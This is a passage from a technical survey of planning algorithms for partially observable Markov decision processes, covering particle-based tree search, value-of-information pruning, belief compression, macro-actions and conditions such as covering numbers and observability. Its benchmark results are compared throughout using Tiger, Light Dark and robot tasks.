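2. If the action has fewer branches than the limit allows, add one for the new observation. Otherwise discard the observation and pick an existing one at random, in proportion to how many times the simulator generated each while the action was still below its limit. If the observations are continuous, that is once each, so all are equally likely.
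3. Add the new state to that branch, with a weight equal to the probability density of the branch's observation in that state.
4. If the branch is new, estimate its value with a rollout. If not, draw a state from the branch in proportion to the weights and continue from there.

In the modified Tiger, suppose that listening has a branch for the observation 0.3. The density of this observation is 0.85/0.5 = 1.7 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15/0.5 = 0.3 if it is on the right, and each state is weighted by its density. Simulations add both kinds of state in equal numbers, so the weights give a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left, and opening the right door is worth 7 instead of 10. In the branches below waiting, every state has a weight of 1, so the belief stays at 0.5 and opening a door is worth 0.

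POMCPOW needs both a simulator and a way to compute the observation density O(s′, a, z). Sunberg and Kochenderfer argue that ordinary particle filters also need this density, and that an approximation may be good enough.

They also tested PFT-DPW, which puts a complete particle filter at each node. Every new branch starts with a fixed number of weighted particles, 20 in their experiments. These represent the belief better than a new POMCPOW branch does, but each simulated step takes longer.

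### Results on the original tasks

Sunberg and Kochenderfer gave each planner one second per action on five tasks:

- In Laser Tag, the pursuit problem described earlier, the laser readings are discrete, but there are more than a million of them.
- In Light Dark, the agent moves along a line and must stop at 0. Stopping there earns 100 and stopping anywhere else loses 100. Its position readings are accurate only near 10, so it should go there first.
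- In Sub Hunt, a submarine looks for another one. Active sonar finds the target at any range but also alerts it, which reduces the chance of a hit to 60%.
- In Van der Pol Tag, the agent chases a target around a plane and can pay 5 points for an accurate measurement. States, actions and observations are all continuous.
- In Multilane, a car has to change lanes three times among drivers whose habits it doesn't know.

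| Task | POMCPOW | PFT-DPW | POMCP with widening | POMCP, discrete observations | DESPOT | QMDP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laser Tag | −10.3 | −11.1 | −10.6 | −14.1 | −8.9 | −10.5 |
| Light Dark | 56.1 | 57.2 | −7.3 | 61.1 | −6.8 | −6.4 |
| Sub Hunt | 69.2 | 77.4 | 28.3 | 28.0 | 26.8 | 28.0 |
| Van der Pol Tag | 29.3 | 27.2 | 16.4 | 14.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Multilane | 30.9 | 21.4 | 29.6 | not tested | 36.0 | not tested |

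On Light Dark and Sub Hunt, DESPOT and POMCP with widening score almost the same as QMDP, as expected from the theorem. In Light Dark, they send the agent straight to 0 without visiting the light. Both planners with weighted particles score far higher on these tasks, where the agent has to give something up to get information.

DESPOT performed best on Laser Tag and Multilane. In Multilane, the car learns about the other drivers by driving among them, so assuming that the uncertainty will disappear does little harm, and a deeper search helps more than a more accurate belief. The single-particle failure matters only when the agent must sacrifice reward to gather information.

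Rounding the observations into bins is a simpler remedy. In Light Dark, which has one reading per step, POMCP with fine bins beat every other planner. But the submarine's sonar in Sub Hunt has eight beams, and even ten bins per beam would give 10⁸ possible observations. Sunberg and Kochenderfer found no bin size that worked for Sub Hunt or Van der Pol Tag.

*Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* (Lim, Becker and colleagues, 2022) repeated four of these tasks with newer planners. On Light Dark, POMCPOW scored 60.6 and the best planner, AdaOPS, scored 61.7, while a hand-written rule that steers to the light and then jumps back to 0 scored 62.0. POMCPOW also did worse on this task with 0.1 seconds of planning per action than with 0.03. Lim and colleagues suspect that branches with a single particle made it overconfident, which is plausible because every POMCPOW branch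 still starts with one particle.

### Treating a set of particles as a state

Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg later gave the first proof that weighted particles lead to good plans, for a simplified planner called POWSS. POWSS samples C observations for every action and weights all C particles for each observation. Its values converge to the optimal ones as C grows, but the full tree is practical only for toy problems. In the modified Tiger problem, POWSS with C = 1 gives the QMDP values, and larger C brings the estimates towards 4.65 and 3.42. POMCPOW's estimates were too low because its averages include exploratory actions, but it still ranked listening well above waiting.

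The 2022 paper generalises this result. It defines a particle belief MDP, a fully observed process in which each state is a set of C weighted particles. To simulate an action, the planner draws one particle and uses it to generate an observation. It then moves all C particles forward and multiplies each weight by the density of that observation. Any planner for fully observed problems can search this process. Lim and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the optimal value of each action in the particle belief MDP is close to its optimal value in the POMDP if C is large enough.

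The proof assumes that:

- there are finitely many actions, rewards are bounded, and the problem ends after D steps;
- the planner can simulate the problem and compute observation densities;
- no sequence of observations is more than L times as likely under one particular path of states as it is on average over all paths.

With an accuracy parameter λ and a permitted failure probability p, the required number of particles is the larger of

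(4V_max L/λ)²

and

(64V_max²/λ²) · [D ln(24 |A|^((D+1)/D) V_max² D/λ²) + ln(1/p)].

The values in the two problems then differ by at most 2λ/(1 − γ). Neither |S| nor |Z| appears in these formulas, so the result holds even when both are infinite.

The second formula still gives an enormous number of particles, about 8 billion for three actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.95, ten steps, an error of 1 point out of 20 and p = 0.05. The planners in the experiments used far fewer. When Lim and colleagues varied C with the number of simulations fixed, performance on Light Dark and Sub Hunt stopped improving at fewer than ten particles, while performance on Laser Tag and Van der Pol Tag kept improving as C rose.

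L can also grow with the size of the problem. With a single tiger that never moves, L is at most 2 however often the agent listens, because each position has a prior probability of one half. With a hundred tigers and one growl from each, the growls are 1.7¹⁰⁰ (about 10²³) times as likely under an arrangement that matches all of them as they are on average. The required C grows with the square of L, to more than 10⁴⁶. This is the collapse of particle weights described earlier, and more precise sensors make it worse. In Light Dark the sensor noise would vanish exactly at the light, so Lim and colleagues added a small constant to keep the weights finite.

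L can also grow with depth. If the tiger moved to a random side before every growl, each further listen could multiply L by 1.7, bringing it to about 41,000 after 20 steps.

Even when L stays small, the particle belief MDP still has to be solved, and its tree branches on every action and every sampled observation. The proof requires accurate estimates at all the nodes at once, so its bound on the failure probability contains a factor of C^D. The rest of the bound shrinks exponentially with C, so a large enough C still makes the bound small. Lim and colleagues describe the guarantees and the practical algorithms as highly sensitive to the horizon. The result removes the direct dependence on the number of states and observations, but not the curse of history.

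Each simulated step also takes longer, because the simulator has to run once for every particle in the set, while POMCP runs it once (*From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, 2026). On a version of Van der Pol Tag with 20 discrete directions, where each simulator call is slow, two planners that move whole particle sets had time to build only very shallow trees. With one second per action, they scored 19.3 and 13.7, against 24.2 for POMCPOW.

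These theorems do not cover POMCPOW, which adds particles gradually and chooses actions by upper confidence bounds. In *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, Kong and Indelman (2026) prove a high-probability bound on the error after a finite number of simulations for a variant called Voro-POMCPOW. They present it as the first such bound for tree search with continuous observations. Voro-POMCPOW assigns a surplus observation to the branch whose central observation is nearest, whereas POMCPOW replaces it with a randomly chosen old one. Its exploration bonus also grows as a power of the number of visits, while POMCP's grows with the logarithm.

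### Ignoring observations that would not change the decision

POMCPOW limits the number of observation branches at every node, whether the observations matter there or not. Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, branch only where the observations are worth enough. At each belief, their method compares two values. The closed-loop value, V_CL(b), is the usual one from the Bellman equation, in which the agent can respond to what it observes. The open-loop value ignores the next observation and only predicts how the action will change the state:

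V_OL(b) = max_a [ R(b, a) + γ V(τ(b, a)) ],

where τ(b, a) is the belief after the prediction step alone. The planner ignores the observation if

V_OL(b) ≥ V_CL(b) − κ|V_CL(b)|,

where κ is a tolerance between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.02, it gives up an observation that would improve the value by 2% or less. V is the value under this same rule, so a plan can ignore observations for several steps and then start using them again.

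In the earlier example with 5 actions and 100 observations, ignoring every observation reduces the number of histories at depth 5 from about 3 × 10¹³ to 5⁵ = 3,125.

VOIMCP, the search algorithm that Laouar and colleagues built on this rule, estimates both values during the search, because computing them exactly at every belief would save nothing. It adds a second copy of each action to POMCP's search. The open-loop copy always produces the same blank observation, so it has only one branch, while the closed-loop copy produces observations as usual. When the search chooses an action to simulate, it lowers the average return of each closed-loop copy by a fraction κ. Simulations therefore use the open-loop copy unless responding to observations has proved clearly better.

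Laouar and colleagues prove that over d steps the rule loses at most

κ · R_max/(1 − γ) · (1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ),

where rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. The expected error of VOIMCP's estimate, measured against the value under the rule, can shrink as fast as 1/√n over n simulations. If κ itself shrinks as the visits accumulate, the estimate converges to the true optimum.

The bound on the loss is weak for practical values of κ. With γ = 0.95 and κ = 0.02, it allows a loss of 40% of the highest possible return. At κ = 0.1, it is at least as large as the largest possible difference in return between two policies. In the experiments, the planner beat the others with values of κ between 0.01 and 0.2, so only the experiments support using the larger values.

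Those experiments used three tasks: tracking a target on a 10 × 10 grid, FieldVisionRockSample, and Laser Tag. The planners had between 100 and 1,000 simulations per action. VOIMCP had the highest average return on all three tasks, ahead of POMCP's search, a version of POMCP with a bonus for unpredictable observations, and a planner that ignored every observation. It also built deeper trees than all of them except the planner that ignored observations. Letting κ shrink during the search added at most another 2.5% to 4%.

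The planner that ignored all observations beat POMCP on FieldVisionRockSample, because POMCP had too few simulations to spread over many noisy observations. The gap might narrow with the 100,000 simulations that Silver and Veness sometimes used. Laouar and colleagues did not compare VOIMCP with DESPOT or POMCPOW, which were designed to handle many observations.

VOIMCP also doesn't fix the single-particle failure. Its proofs assume finitely many observations, and each closed-loop branch contains only states that produced exactly the same observation. With a continuous sensor, each of these branches would still end up with one particle, so the method would need weighted particles as well.

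### When an observation is safe to ignore

A planner can safely ignore an observation if the agent would do the same thing next whatever it saw, and would not need the information later or could get it again in time. A robot halfway down a long corridor will keep going for any plausible laser reading. Two readings may lead to quite different beliefs about its position, so a method that merges similar beliefs, such as AdaOPS, would keep them separate. VOIMCP can merge them because they lead to the same action. In the modified Tiger problem, ignoring the number observed after waiting loses nothing.

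If the agent ignores the number that follows listening, it loses 2 points by listening and its belief stays at 0.5, so opening a door afterwards is worth 0 instead of 7. It can then do no better than open a door at random straight away, and the value of its best plan falls from 4.65 to 0. The rule handles this case correctly if its estimates are accurate, because the entire value comes from the observation.

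The estimates are least reliable when information becomes useful only many steps after it is gathered. Suppose a robot has to read a sign now in order to choose between two rooms 15 steps later. Until the search has found the right room for each reading, responding to the sign looks no better than ignoring it, and the search also subtracts κ from the closed-loop copy's score. Most simulations then go to the branch that ignores the sign. Laouar and colleagues acknowledge that the search may keep choosing open-loop actions when information is valuable but the simulations don't show its value.

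In the tests, the agent still updated its belief with every real observation before planning again, so VOIMCP discarded only simulated ones. This helps an agent that receives information anyway, like the robot in the corridor, but not one that must decide to go and look, because a plan that ignores the sign gives the robot no reason to walk over to it.

The tolerance is also relative to the total value. Laouar and colleagues prefer this to the fixed threshold of an earlier method because multiplying all rewards by ten then doesn't change the rule's decisions. Adding a constant to every reward does change them, even though the best policy for a fixed-length task stays the same. With κ = 0.02, the planner would keep an observation worth 15 points if the closed-loop value were 100, but ignore it if a constant bonus at every step had raised that value to 1,000.

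## Smaller beliefs and longer steps

The planners described so far work on the POMDP as the designer wrote it. A designer can also simplify the problem before planning starts, either by describing each belief with fewer numbers or by letting each decision cover several steps. Either change can make an impossible search easy, but the best plan for the simplified problem may be poor for the original.

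### Tracking only what is hidden

A robot often knows part of the state exactly. *POMDPs for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability* (Ong, Png and colleagues, 2009) splits the state into a visible part x and a hidden part y, so the agent needs a belief only over y.

Du, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *A POMDP Approach to Robot Motion Planning under Uncertainty*, apply this to a robot that looks after a person in an office building with 124 cells. The robot knows its own cell and whether the person is calling for help, but not where the person is. There are 124 × 2 × 124 = 30,752 states, so an ordinary belief is a list of 30,752 probabilities. Because the robot always knows which of the 248 possible values of the visible part, x, is correct, all but 124 of those probabilities are zero. A belief can therefore be stored as the value of x and a list of 124 probabilities for y, the person's cell.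 The α-vectors also shrink to 124 entries, with a separate set for each x. If every state could lead to every other, predicting the next belief would take about 946 million operations with the full list, but 15,376 for a given action and next x with the shorter one.

Nothing is lost if x really is visible. Du and colleagues assume that the robot can locate itself accurately enough to treat its position as known. If that assumption fails, the planner still assigns no value to having the robot check where it is.

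SARSOP used the split form and found a reasonable policy for the 124-cell building in about 20 minutes. HSVI2 had to use the ordinary form and could not load the model. On a coarser grid of 38 cells, SARSOP earned 29.1 after one minute of planning, HSVI2 earned 27.2 after an hour, and QMDP earned 10.0. This comparison changes both the solver and the form of the belief, but SARSOP and HSVI2 took the same time on a separate grasping task, so the split form probably explains most of the difference between them.

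The hidden part can still be too large. If the robot looked after two people, y would have 124² = 15,376 values, and with three it would have 1.9 million. The split also leaves the belief tree with the same branches for actions and observations.

### Keeping only what affects reward

Some hidden variables make no difference to the reward. Poupart and Boutilier, in *Value-directed Compression of POMDPs*, give a procedure that finds the smallest linear summary of a belief from which an agent can still predict its rewards under any policy. It builds up a set of vectors, each with one entry per state:

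1. Start with the reward vectors, which list R(s, a) for every state.
2. For each vector v in the set, each action a and each observation z, compute a new vector with the entries Σ_s′ T(s, a, s′) O(s′, a, z) v(s′).
3. Add the new vector to the set unless it is a weighted sum of vectors already there.
4. Stop when no action and observation produce anything new.

For each vector v in the set, the compressed belief stores the average Σ_s b(s) v(s). The calculation in the second step is the projection from the exact backup without the discount factor. Every α-vector is a sum of reward vectors and their projections, so the compressed belief is enough to calculate the value of any conditional plan.

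Suppose the Tiger problem also had ten lamps that the agent could not see and that affected nothing. The problem would then have 2¹¹ = 2,048 states, but the rewards and growls would still depend only on the tiger, so the procedure would stop at two vectors.

If the agent could see the lamps, and each tended to stay on or off, lossless compression would have to keep track of them, because it preserves the value of every policy, even a bad one like opening the left door whenever a certain lamp is on. Poupart and Boutilier note that observations tend to make lossless compression harder in this way. They also show that a POMDP with random transitions and rewards almost never compresses, so the method depends on structure in the problem.

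When lossless compression doesn't shrink a problem enough, the planner can drop more vectors and accept some error. Poupart and Boutilier tested this on a small 32-state problem about fetching coffee. Seven numbers were enough to represent a belief without loss. With as few as three, the resulting policies lost on average no more than about 3% of the optimal return. Their theoretical bound on the loss is much looser, because an error in predicting the next compressed belief can compound over time.

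The method later made planning possible on far larger problems. Poupart and Boutilier (2004), in *VDCBPI*, combined it with a planner that limits the policy's size and used the combination to manage simulated computer networks of up to 25 machines, which have about 33 million states. Vectors with one entry per state would be very long, so the method needs a compact way to store them, such as decision diagrams that store repeated values once. On a network of 25 machines with three branches, the policy earned 164.8, against 152.3 for a simple heuristic and 147.1 for doing nothing. On a ring of 25 machines, it earned 151.4, slightly less than the heuristic's 152.3.

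### Fitting a surface to the beliefs that occur

A robot moving around a building usually has a belief with one or two compact peaks. The peaks move, widen and narrow, but the probability almost never scatters across the map at random. Roy, Gordon and Thrun (2011) use this regularity in *Finding Approximate POMDP Solutions Through Belief Compression*. They collect a sample of beliefs by simulating a simple controller, then fit a low-dimensional surface that passes close to all of them.

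The standard tool for this is principal components analysis (PCA), which approximates each belief as a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns. It works badly for probabilities. Adding patterns together is an inefficient way to move a peak from one place to another, and the sum can contain negative numbers. Roy and colleagues take the exponential of the weighted sum instead:

b(s) ≈ exp(Σ_j U(s, j) c_j),

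where the patterns U stay fixed and the few numbers c_j describe the belief. The exponential is always positive. It also suits peaks, because the logarithm of a bell curve along a line has the form c₀ + c₁s + c₂s². Three patterns (a constant, s and s²) can therefore represent a bell curve with any centre and any width.

In a maze of two circular corridors with 100 cells each, PCA needed 10 to 15 patterns to represent the beliefs well, while the exponential version needed four. In a simulated building with 799 states, the exponential version needed five.

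The planner then lays a grid over the compressed beliefs and treats each grid point as a state in an ordinary MDP. To find where an action leads, it rebuilds the full belief, applies the usual belief update for each observation, compresses the result and moves it to a nearby grid point. If five numbers describe each compressed belief and each number can take ten values, the grid has 100,000 points. A regular grid over full beliefs was impractical even with 100 states. The planner cannot use α-vectors, because the value function is no longer convex after a nonlinear change of coordinates.

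In Roy and colleagues' hardest test, a nursing robot searched for a person wandering around a building at random. The map had 20,230 cells, and the robot's belief about the person's position was compressed to six numbers. A controller that always drove to the most likely position went to the far end of a corridor before searching a room, which let the person slip out behind it into the part already searched. The policy computed from compressed beliefs went only partway down the corridor, returned to search the room and then finished the corridor, so the person could not get past. On average, it found the person almost as fast as a controller that always knew the person's position. A policy based on ordinary PCA with 40 patterns took about six times as long. The good result also depended on refining the grid, since the first grid gave a much worse policy.

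The method can lose information in two ways. The surface is fitted to 500 beliefs sampled using a simple controller, and a better policy may lead to beliefs that it represents poorly. The fit also minimises error in the probabilities and ignores reward, so it may lose a small difference that matters to a decision. Value-directed compression uses the right criterion but only linear summaries, and Roy and colleagues argued that linear compression would not scale to the problems they wanted to solve. Their argument seems right for a robot's position. The 25-machine networks had far more states, but a different structure.

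Both compression methods, like Boyen and Koller's projection, reduce the computation each belief requires, but a policy that requires planning 30 steps ahead still requires all 30 steps after compression.

### Deciding less often

A macro-action is a sequence of actions that the agent carries out as a single decision. It shortens the horizon because the planner has to consider alternatives only when a macro-action ends.

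In a problem with three actions and two observations, a full 30-step lookahead tree has 6³⁰ leaves, or about 2 × 10²³. If the agent instead chooses among M macro-actions of ten steps each, and the planner distinguishes M′ outcomes for each, three decisions cover the same 30 steps and the tree has (MM′)³ leaves. With five macro-actions and four outcomes for each, the tree has 20³ = 8,000 leaves.

The saving depends on keeping M′ small, which does not happen automatically. The agent still receives an observation at every step, so ten steps with two possible observations each can produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences, each of which may lead to a different belief.

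| How the planner treats observations within a macro-action | Outcomes M′ | Leaves with five macro-actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinguishes every sequence | 1,024 | 134 billion |
| Counts the growls on each side | 11 | 166,375 |
| Sorts the results into four groups | 4 | 8,000 |
| Ignores them | 1 | 125 |

If the macro-action is to listen ten times in Tiger, the planner can just count the growls heard from each side, because their order doesn't affect the resulting belief. Most problems have no such exact summary, so the planner has to group observation sequences that lead to somewhat different beliefs, or sample a few sequences.

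A macro-action also prevents the agent from reacting partway through. In Tiger, the best policy listens until one side is two growls ahead. Listening in pairs doesn't reduce the reward, because a lead of two can arise only after an even number of growls. If the agent can listen only in threes, and opens a door once the lead is at least two, it will often hear a third growl when two would have been enough. It opens the right door more often, but takes 4.3 listens per door on average instead of 2.7, and its average reward per step falls from 1.08 to 0.90.

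The designer therefore has to find macro-actions that are long enough to shorten the search and still suit the task.

### Milestones for long journeys

Milestone Guided Sampling (MiGS), a method by Du and colleagues, generates macro-actions from a map of the state space. The planner samples states, called milestones, and connects nearby ones. Each connection stores a sequence of actions that takes the robot from one milestone to the next, and one sampled sequence of the observations it might receive on the way. To extend the belief tree, the planner picks a milestone that is possible under the current belief, follows one of its connections, and updates the belief with the stored actions and observations.

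If each milestone has at most d connections of ℓ steps each, a tree covering h steps has on the order of d^(h/ℓ) beliefs. For a drone with five actions and 14 observations that must plan 40 steps ahead, the full tree has 70⁴⁰, or about 6 × 10⁷³, leaves. With ten connections per milestone and ten steps per connection, the milestone tree has 10⁴, or 10,000, leaves.

Storing only one observation sequence per connection is a strong simplification, which Du and colleagues justify by arguing that many sequences affect the belief similarly. The planner starts with a few milestones that are far apart and gradually adds more, making the connections shorter and the plan more flexible. Du and colleagues report a proof that the error is bounded if the planner samples states and beliefs densely enough. But as ℓ shrinks, h/ℓ grows, and the exponential growth returns.

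One test of MiGS simulated a drone flying indoors without satellite positioning. The problem has 16,969 states. The drone can drift sideways, must avoid danger zones, and can work out its position only when close to a landmark and facing it. MiGS reached the goal in 88.2% of runs after about 17 minutes of planning, while HSVI2 reached it in 24.0% after two hours. QMDP reached it in 0.1%.

### Learning macro-actions or generating them on the spot

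MAGIC, which Lee, Cai and Hsu introduced in 2021, learns its macro-actions from simulated experience. One neural network proposes macro-actions and another estimates how well they will work, and DESPOT then searches using the proposals. In *Think Fast and Far* (2026), Liang, Kim and colleagues trained MAGIC for about three hours per task. It succeeded in 88% of runs on a version of Light Dark, but in none on a long maze. They attribute the failure on the maze to the difficulty of learning suitable fixed-length macro-actions.

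The ROP-RAS3 planner generates macro-actions while it searches. It relies on recent software for ordinary motion planning, which finds a collision-free path when the state is known. This software can produce tens of thousands of paths a second by checking many points along a path in parallel. ROP-RAS3 draws a possible state from the belief, picks a target such as the goal or a landmark, uses the software to find a path between them, and turns that path into a macro-action. Because it chooses the state and target at random, each macro-action has some probability of being proposed, and the reference policy is this probability distribution over macro-actions.

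Fast proposals alone would not help enough, because an ordinary search then has to compare all of them at every belief and take the best. Liang and colleagues avoid this by changing the objective. Let π̄(a | b) be the probability that the reference policy proposes action a at belief b. Their agent maximises its expected reward minus a penalty for departing from π̄, equal to the relative entropy between the two policies divided by a constant β. With this penalty, the best value at a belief has an exact formula:

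V(b) = (1/β) ln Σ_a π̄(a | b) exp(β Q(b, a)),

where Q(b, a) is the value of taking a and continuing well. When actions are continuous, an integral replaces the sum. The usual maximum over actions has become an average, and the planner can estimate an average from a sample. It never has to list the actions or search for the best one, which would be difficult when each action sets the positions of seven robot joints. At the end it chooses each action with probability proportional to π̄(a | b) exp(β Q(b, a)).

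For example, an agent in Tiger might have one step left, a belief of 0.5 and a reference policy that picks each of the three actions equally often. Listening is worth −1 and opening either door is worth −45. With β = 0.2, the value Liang and colleagues used, the formula gives V = −6.5 instead of −1, but the agent still listens more than 99.9% of the time. The 5.5-point difference is the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

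The penalty matters more for actions that the reference policy rarely proposes. If the policy proposes one action a hundred times less often than another, the rarer action must be worth ln(100)/0.2 ≈ 23 more points to be equally likely to be chosen. An action the policy never proposes can't be chosen, however good it is.

Liang and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the method converges at a rate that depends on the number of actions sampled rather than the total number of actions. The proof covers the penalised objective, whose best policy may differ from that of the original POMDP. The rate also still includes a factor that grows exponentially with the number of decisions, so the result doesn't remove the curse of history.

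### Results on long robot tasks

Liang and colleagues ran ROP-RAS3 on four navigation tasks and three with a seven-jointed robot arm. In Maze2D, a robot has to make detours to landmarks to find out where it is. In Random3D, a drone navigates among random obstacles. In the pursuit task, four drones chase a target that jumps to the opposite side of the map when it reaches the edge. In Shelf-Move, the hardest task, the arm has to move other cans out of the way to take one from the back of a shelf, then put it in a reserved place.

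Two of the comparison methods used the same source of macro-actions. One followed a proposed path without planning under uncertainty, and the other gave the proposals to POMCP. The table shows the percentage of 30 runs that succeeded. Where a method had two versions, it shows the better one.

| Task | Fewest steps needed without uncertainty | Proposed paths alone | POMCP with the same proposals | ROP-RAS3 |
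| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light Dark | 8 | 76 | 80 | 97 |
| Maze2D | 100 | 50 | 0 | 90 |
| Random3D, 100 obstacles | 40 | 30 | 13 | 67 |
| Pursuit with four drones | 20 | 27 | 67 | 90 |
| Arm: find a hidden goal | 50 | 10 | 77 | 100 |
| Arm: scan for obstacles | 80 | 0 | 27 | 80 |
| Arm: Shelf-Move | 300 | 10 | 10 | 70 |

With only 30 runs per task, ROP-RAS3's lead over MAGIC's 88% on Light Dark is within sampling error, but its leads on the longer tasks are much too large for that. Since POMCP had the same macro-actions, most of ROP-RAS3's advantage on those tasks must come from how it searches. It continues down the tree from each newly sampled macro-action instead of first trying all the alternatives, so it can look far ahead with even a hundred simulations. On Shelf-Move it needed about nine seconds of planning per decision, and its runs averaged 2,470 steps. Liang and colleagues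 give the task's horizon as 1,500 steps in one place and 3,000 in another.

The designers also helped the planner by specifying which kinds of state are worth visiting. When Liang and colleagues replaced those targets with random points, success on Maze2D fell to 13%, even with three seconds of planning per decision instead of one. Success on the pursuit task never fell below 40%, because there are many ways to surround a target but only a few safe routes through the maze.

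### Plans the simplified problem leaves out

More computing time cannot recover a plan that the simplified problem has ruled out. In Roy and colleagues' maze of two corridors, an older method did very badly because it summarised each belief by only the most likely state and the overall amount of uncertainty. An agent that knows its corridor but is unsure of its position along it can have the same summary as one that knows its position but not its corridor. Only the second agent needs to check which corridor it is in, but the planner has to choose the same action for both, however finely it searches.

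Macro-actions and reference policies exclude plans in a similar way. If no macro-action passes near a landmark, the planner cannot send the robot there to find its own position. Some methods can relax the restriction gradually, as MiGS does by adding milestones. A planner can also use each solution as the next reference policy. According to Liang and colleagues, this leads to the optimal policy for the original POMDP but takes more computation.

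A designer can get a fair estimate of a finished policy's return by simulating it in the original problem, but this doesn't show how much a better policy would earn. An upper bound computed for the original problem, like HSVI's, would show how large the loss could be, but such bounds are hard to compute for the problems that most need simplifying. Poupart and Boutilier compared their policies for the largest networks with a heuristic and with doing nothing, so the reward lost through compression on those networks is unknown.

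## Conditions under which planning becomes easier

The hardness theorems are about POMDPs in general, so a fast planner with a guarantee must rely on a property that only some problems have. One such property is that all reachable beliefs lie close to a small set of beliefs. Another is that every observation provides a minimum amount of information about the state.

### Covering the reachable beliefs

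Point-based solvers did surprisingly well on Tag, which has 870 states, finding a good policy with only a few hundred beliefs. *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?* (Hsu, Lee and Rong, 2007) reports that a sample of Tag's reachable beliefs spans at least 860 dimensions, so the solvers' success can't be explained by reachable beliefs occupying far fewer dimensions than the whole belief space.

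They proposed a different measure of difficulty. The δ-covering number, C(δ), is the smallest number of beliefs such that every reachable belief lies within δ of at least one of them. Distance is again the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Their main theorem states that a planner can find the value of the starting belief to within ε in time

O(h · C(δ/2) · |A||Z||S| · (|S| + C(δ/2))),

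where δ = (1 − γ)²ε/(2γR_max), R_max is the largest reward or penalty, and h is the depth at which γʰR_max/(1 − γ) falls to ε/2.

The planner searches the belief tree depth-first to depth h and keeps a list of the beliefs it has evaluated at each level. When it reaches a new belief within δ of one on the list, it copies the old value instead of searching further. POMCGS merges beliefs in a similar way. The values of beliefs within δ of each other differ by at most δR_max/(1 − γ), so copying adds at most that much error at each level. After discounting, the copying errors total at most ε/2, and stopping at depth h adds at most another ε/2. The beliefs on each list are at least δ apart, so each list holds at most C(δ/2) beliefs.

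For Tiger with γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, these formulas give δ ≈ 0.000013 and a depth of 162. Beliefs with a lead of seven or more growls are all within δ of one another, so each list contains at most 15 beliefs. The planner expands fewer than 2,500 beliefs in total, although the tree has about 10¹²⁶ histories at that depth.

The method also works when no two histories give exactly the same belief. In the version of Tiger where the tiger sometimes moves, the number of distinct beliefs can grow exponentially with depth. But they all lie on a line, and only about 152,000 beliefs spaced δ apart fit on it.

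This search gives the value of one belief. To act, the agent can run it again at each step for the beliefs that might come next. Computing a policy in advance is harder, because Hsu and colleagues knew of no efficient way to find a set that covers all the reachable beliefs. They instead simulate the current policy repeatedly, add any belief that the lists don't yet cover, and stop when a large batch of simulations produces no uncovered beliefs. With high probability, the resulting policy is within ε of optimal from the starting belief.

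### When someone supplies the beliefs

Planning remains NP-hard even when a few beliefs cover all the beliefs an optimal agent can reach. Hsu and colleagues prove this with a search problem. A target is hidden at one of n places, and the searcher collects a reward at the exit if it has passed the target. Moving between two places carries a penalty of c if a given graph links them and 2c if it doesn't. If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every place exactly once, the best plan is to follow it. The searcher sees nothing informative on the way, so this plan passes through only about n beliefs. However, finding the plan requires finding the cycle, which is an NP-complete problem.

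Planning is no longer hard if the planner is given a suitable set B of beliefs. Each belief in B must be reachable under an optimal policy, and every other belief reachable in this way must lie within δ of one in B. The planner backs up only the beliefs in B, and takes the value of each next belief from its nearest neighbour in B. It rules out any action that could lead to a belief farther than δ from everything in B, since no optimal policy would lead there. If the sizes of the POMDP are treated as fixed, this takes time of order |B|² + h|B|.

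### What makes the covering number small

Visible state variables help most. Suppose there are d variables with k values each, and the agent always sees d′ of them. A belief then spreads over at most m = k^(d − d′) states, and the covering number is at most

k^(d′) · (m/δ)^m.

With ten hidden binary variables and δ = 0.1, this bound is more than 10⁴¹⁰⁶. If the agent sees seven of the ten, the bound falls to about 2 × 10¹⁷.

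Accurate sensors also make planning easier, even when no variable is fully visible, because they leave only a few states possible. If each belief assigns nonzero probability to at most m of the n states, the covering number is of order nᵐ(m/δ)ᵐ.

Very uncertain beliefs can also be easy to cover. If actions are imprecise and observations provide little information, probability tends to spread smoothly over neighbouring states, and a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns may describe every belief that arises. The covering number is then exponential in the number of patterns rather than the number of states.

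Some actions have the same effect in any order. For example, a robot far from any wall might move north, south, east or west with the same pattern of errors everywhere. After 20 moves without an observation, there are 4²⁰ (about a trillion) possible sequences of moves, but the belief depends only on how many times the robot moved in each direction, which leaves 1,771 possibilities. Order can matter when the robot is near a wall or makes observations between moves. Hsu and colleagues extend the argument to a robot that occasionally takes a very accurate reading of its position, by treating each reading as a fresh start.

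In Tag the robot always sees its own position, so the reachable beliefs form 29 sets of about 29 dimensions each, plus the 29 beliefs in which it has caught the opponent. Hsu and colleagues bound the covering number by 30 · (30/δ)³⁰. For an error of 1 point, the theorem then gives an upper bound of about 10¹⁷¹ beliefs. That is far fewer than the roughly 10⁶¹⁹⁶ that the same reasoning gives if all 870 states are hidden, but PBVI needed only 256. The covering number explains why Tag is easier than one would expect from its number of states, but the bounds on it are much too loose to predict how long a solver will take.

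### Observability

A designer often has little control over how a system behaves but can add or improve sensors. Golowich and colleagues therefore looked for a condition on the observations alone. They adopted one that Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour had introduced in 2007 for tracking hidden states. A POMDP is observable with constant ω > 0 if, for any two beliefs b and b′,

Σ_z |Pr(z | b) − Pr(z | b′)| ≥ ω Σ_s |b(s) − b′(s)|.

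Here Pr(z | b) is the probability of observing z when the state is distributed according to b. Very different beliefs must predict noticeably different observations. The constant is 1 if the agent sees the state and 0 if two different beliefs predict the same observations. A sensor that reports the true state with probability ω, and a random state otherwise, has a constant of ω.

Tiger has ω = 0.7 if every growl is 85% reliable, including the one after a door opens. In the original problem that growl carries no information, so the condition fails. The examples below use the version with reliable growls.

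It is not enough for every pair of states to produce different observations. Suppose a hidden fact is either X or Y, and the state also contains a coin that the process tosses again at every step. The observation is a number from 1 to 4:

| Hidden fact | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X | 1 or 3, equally likely | 2 or 4, equally likely |
| Y | 1 or 2, equally likely | 3 or 4, equally likely |

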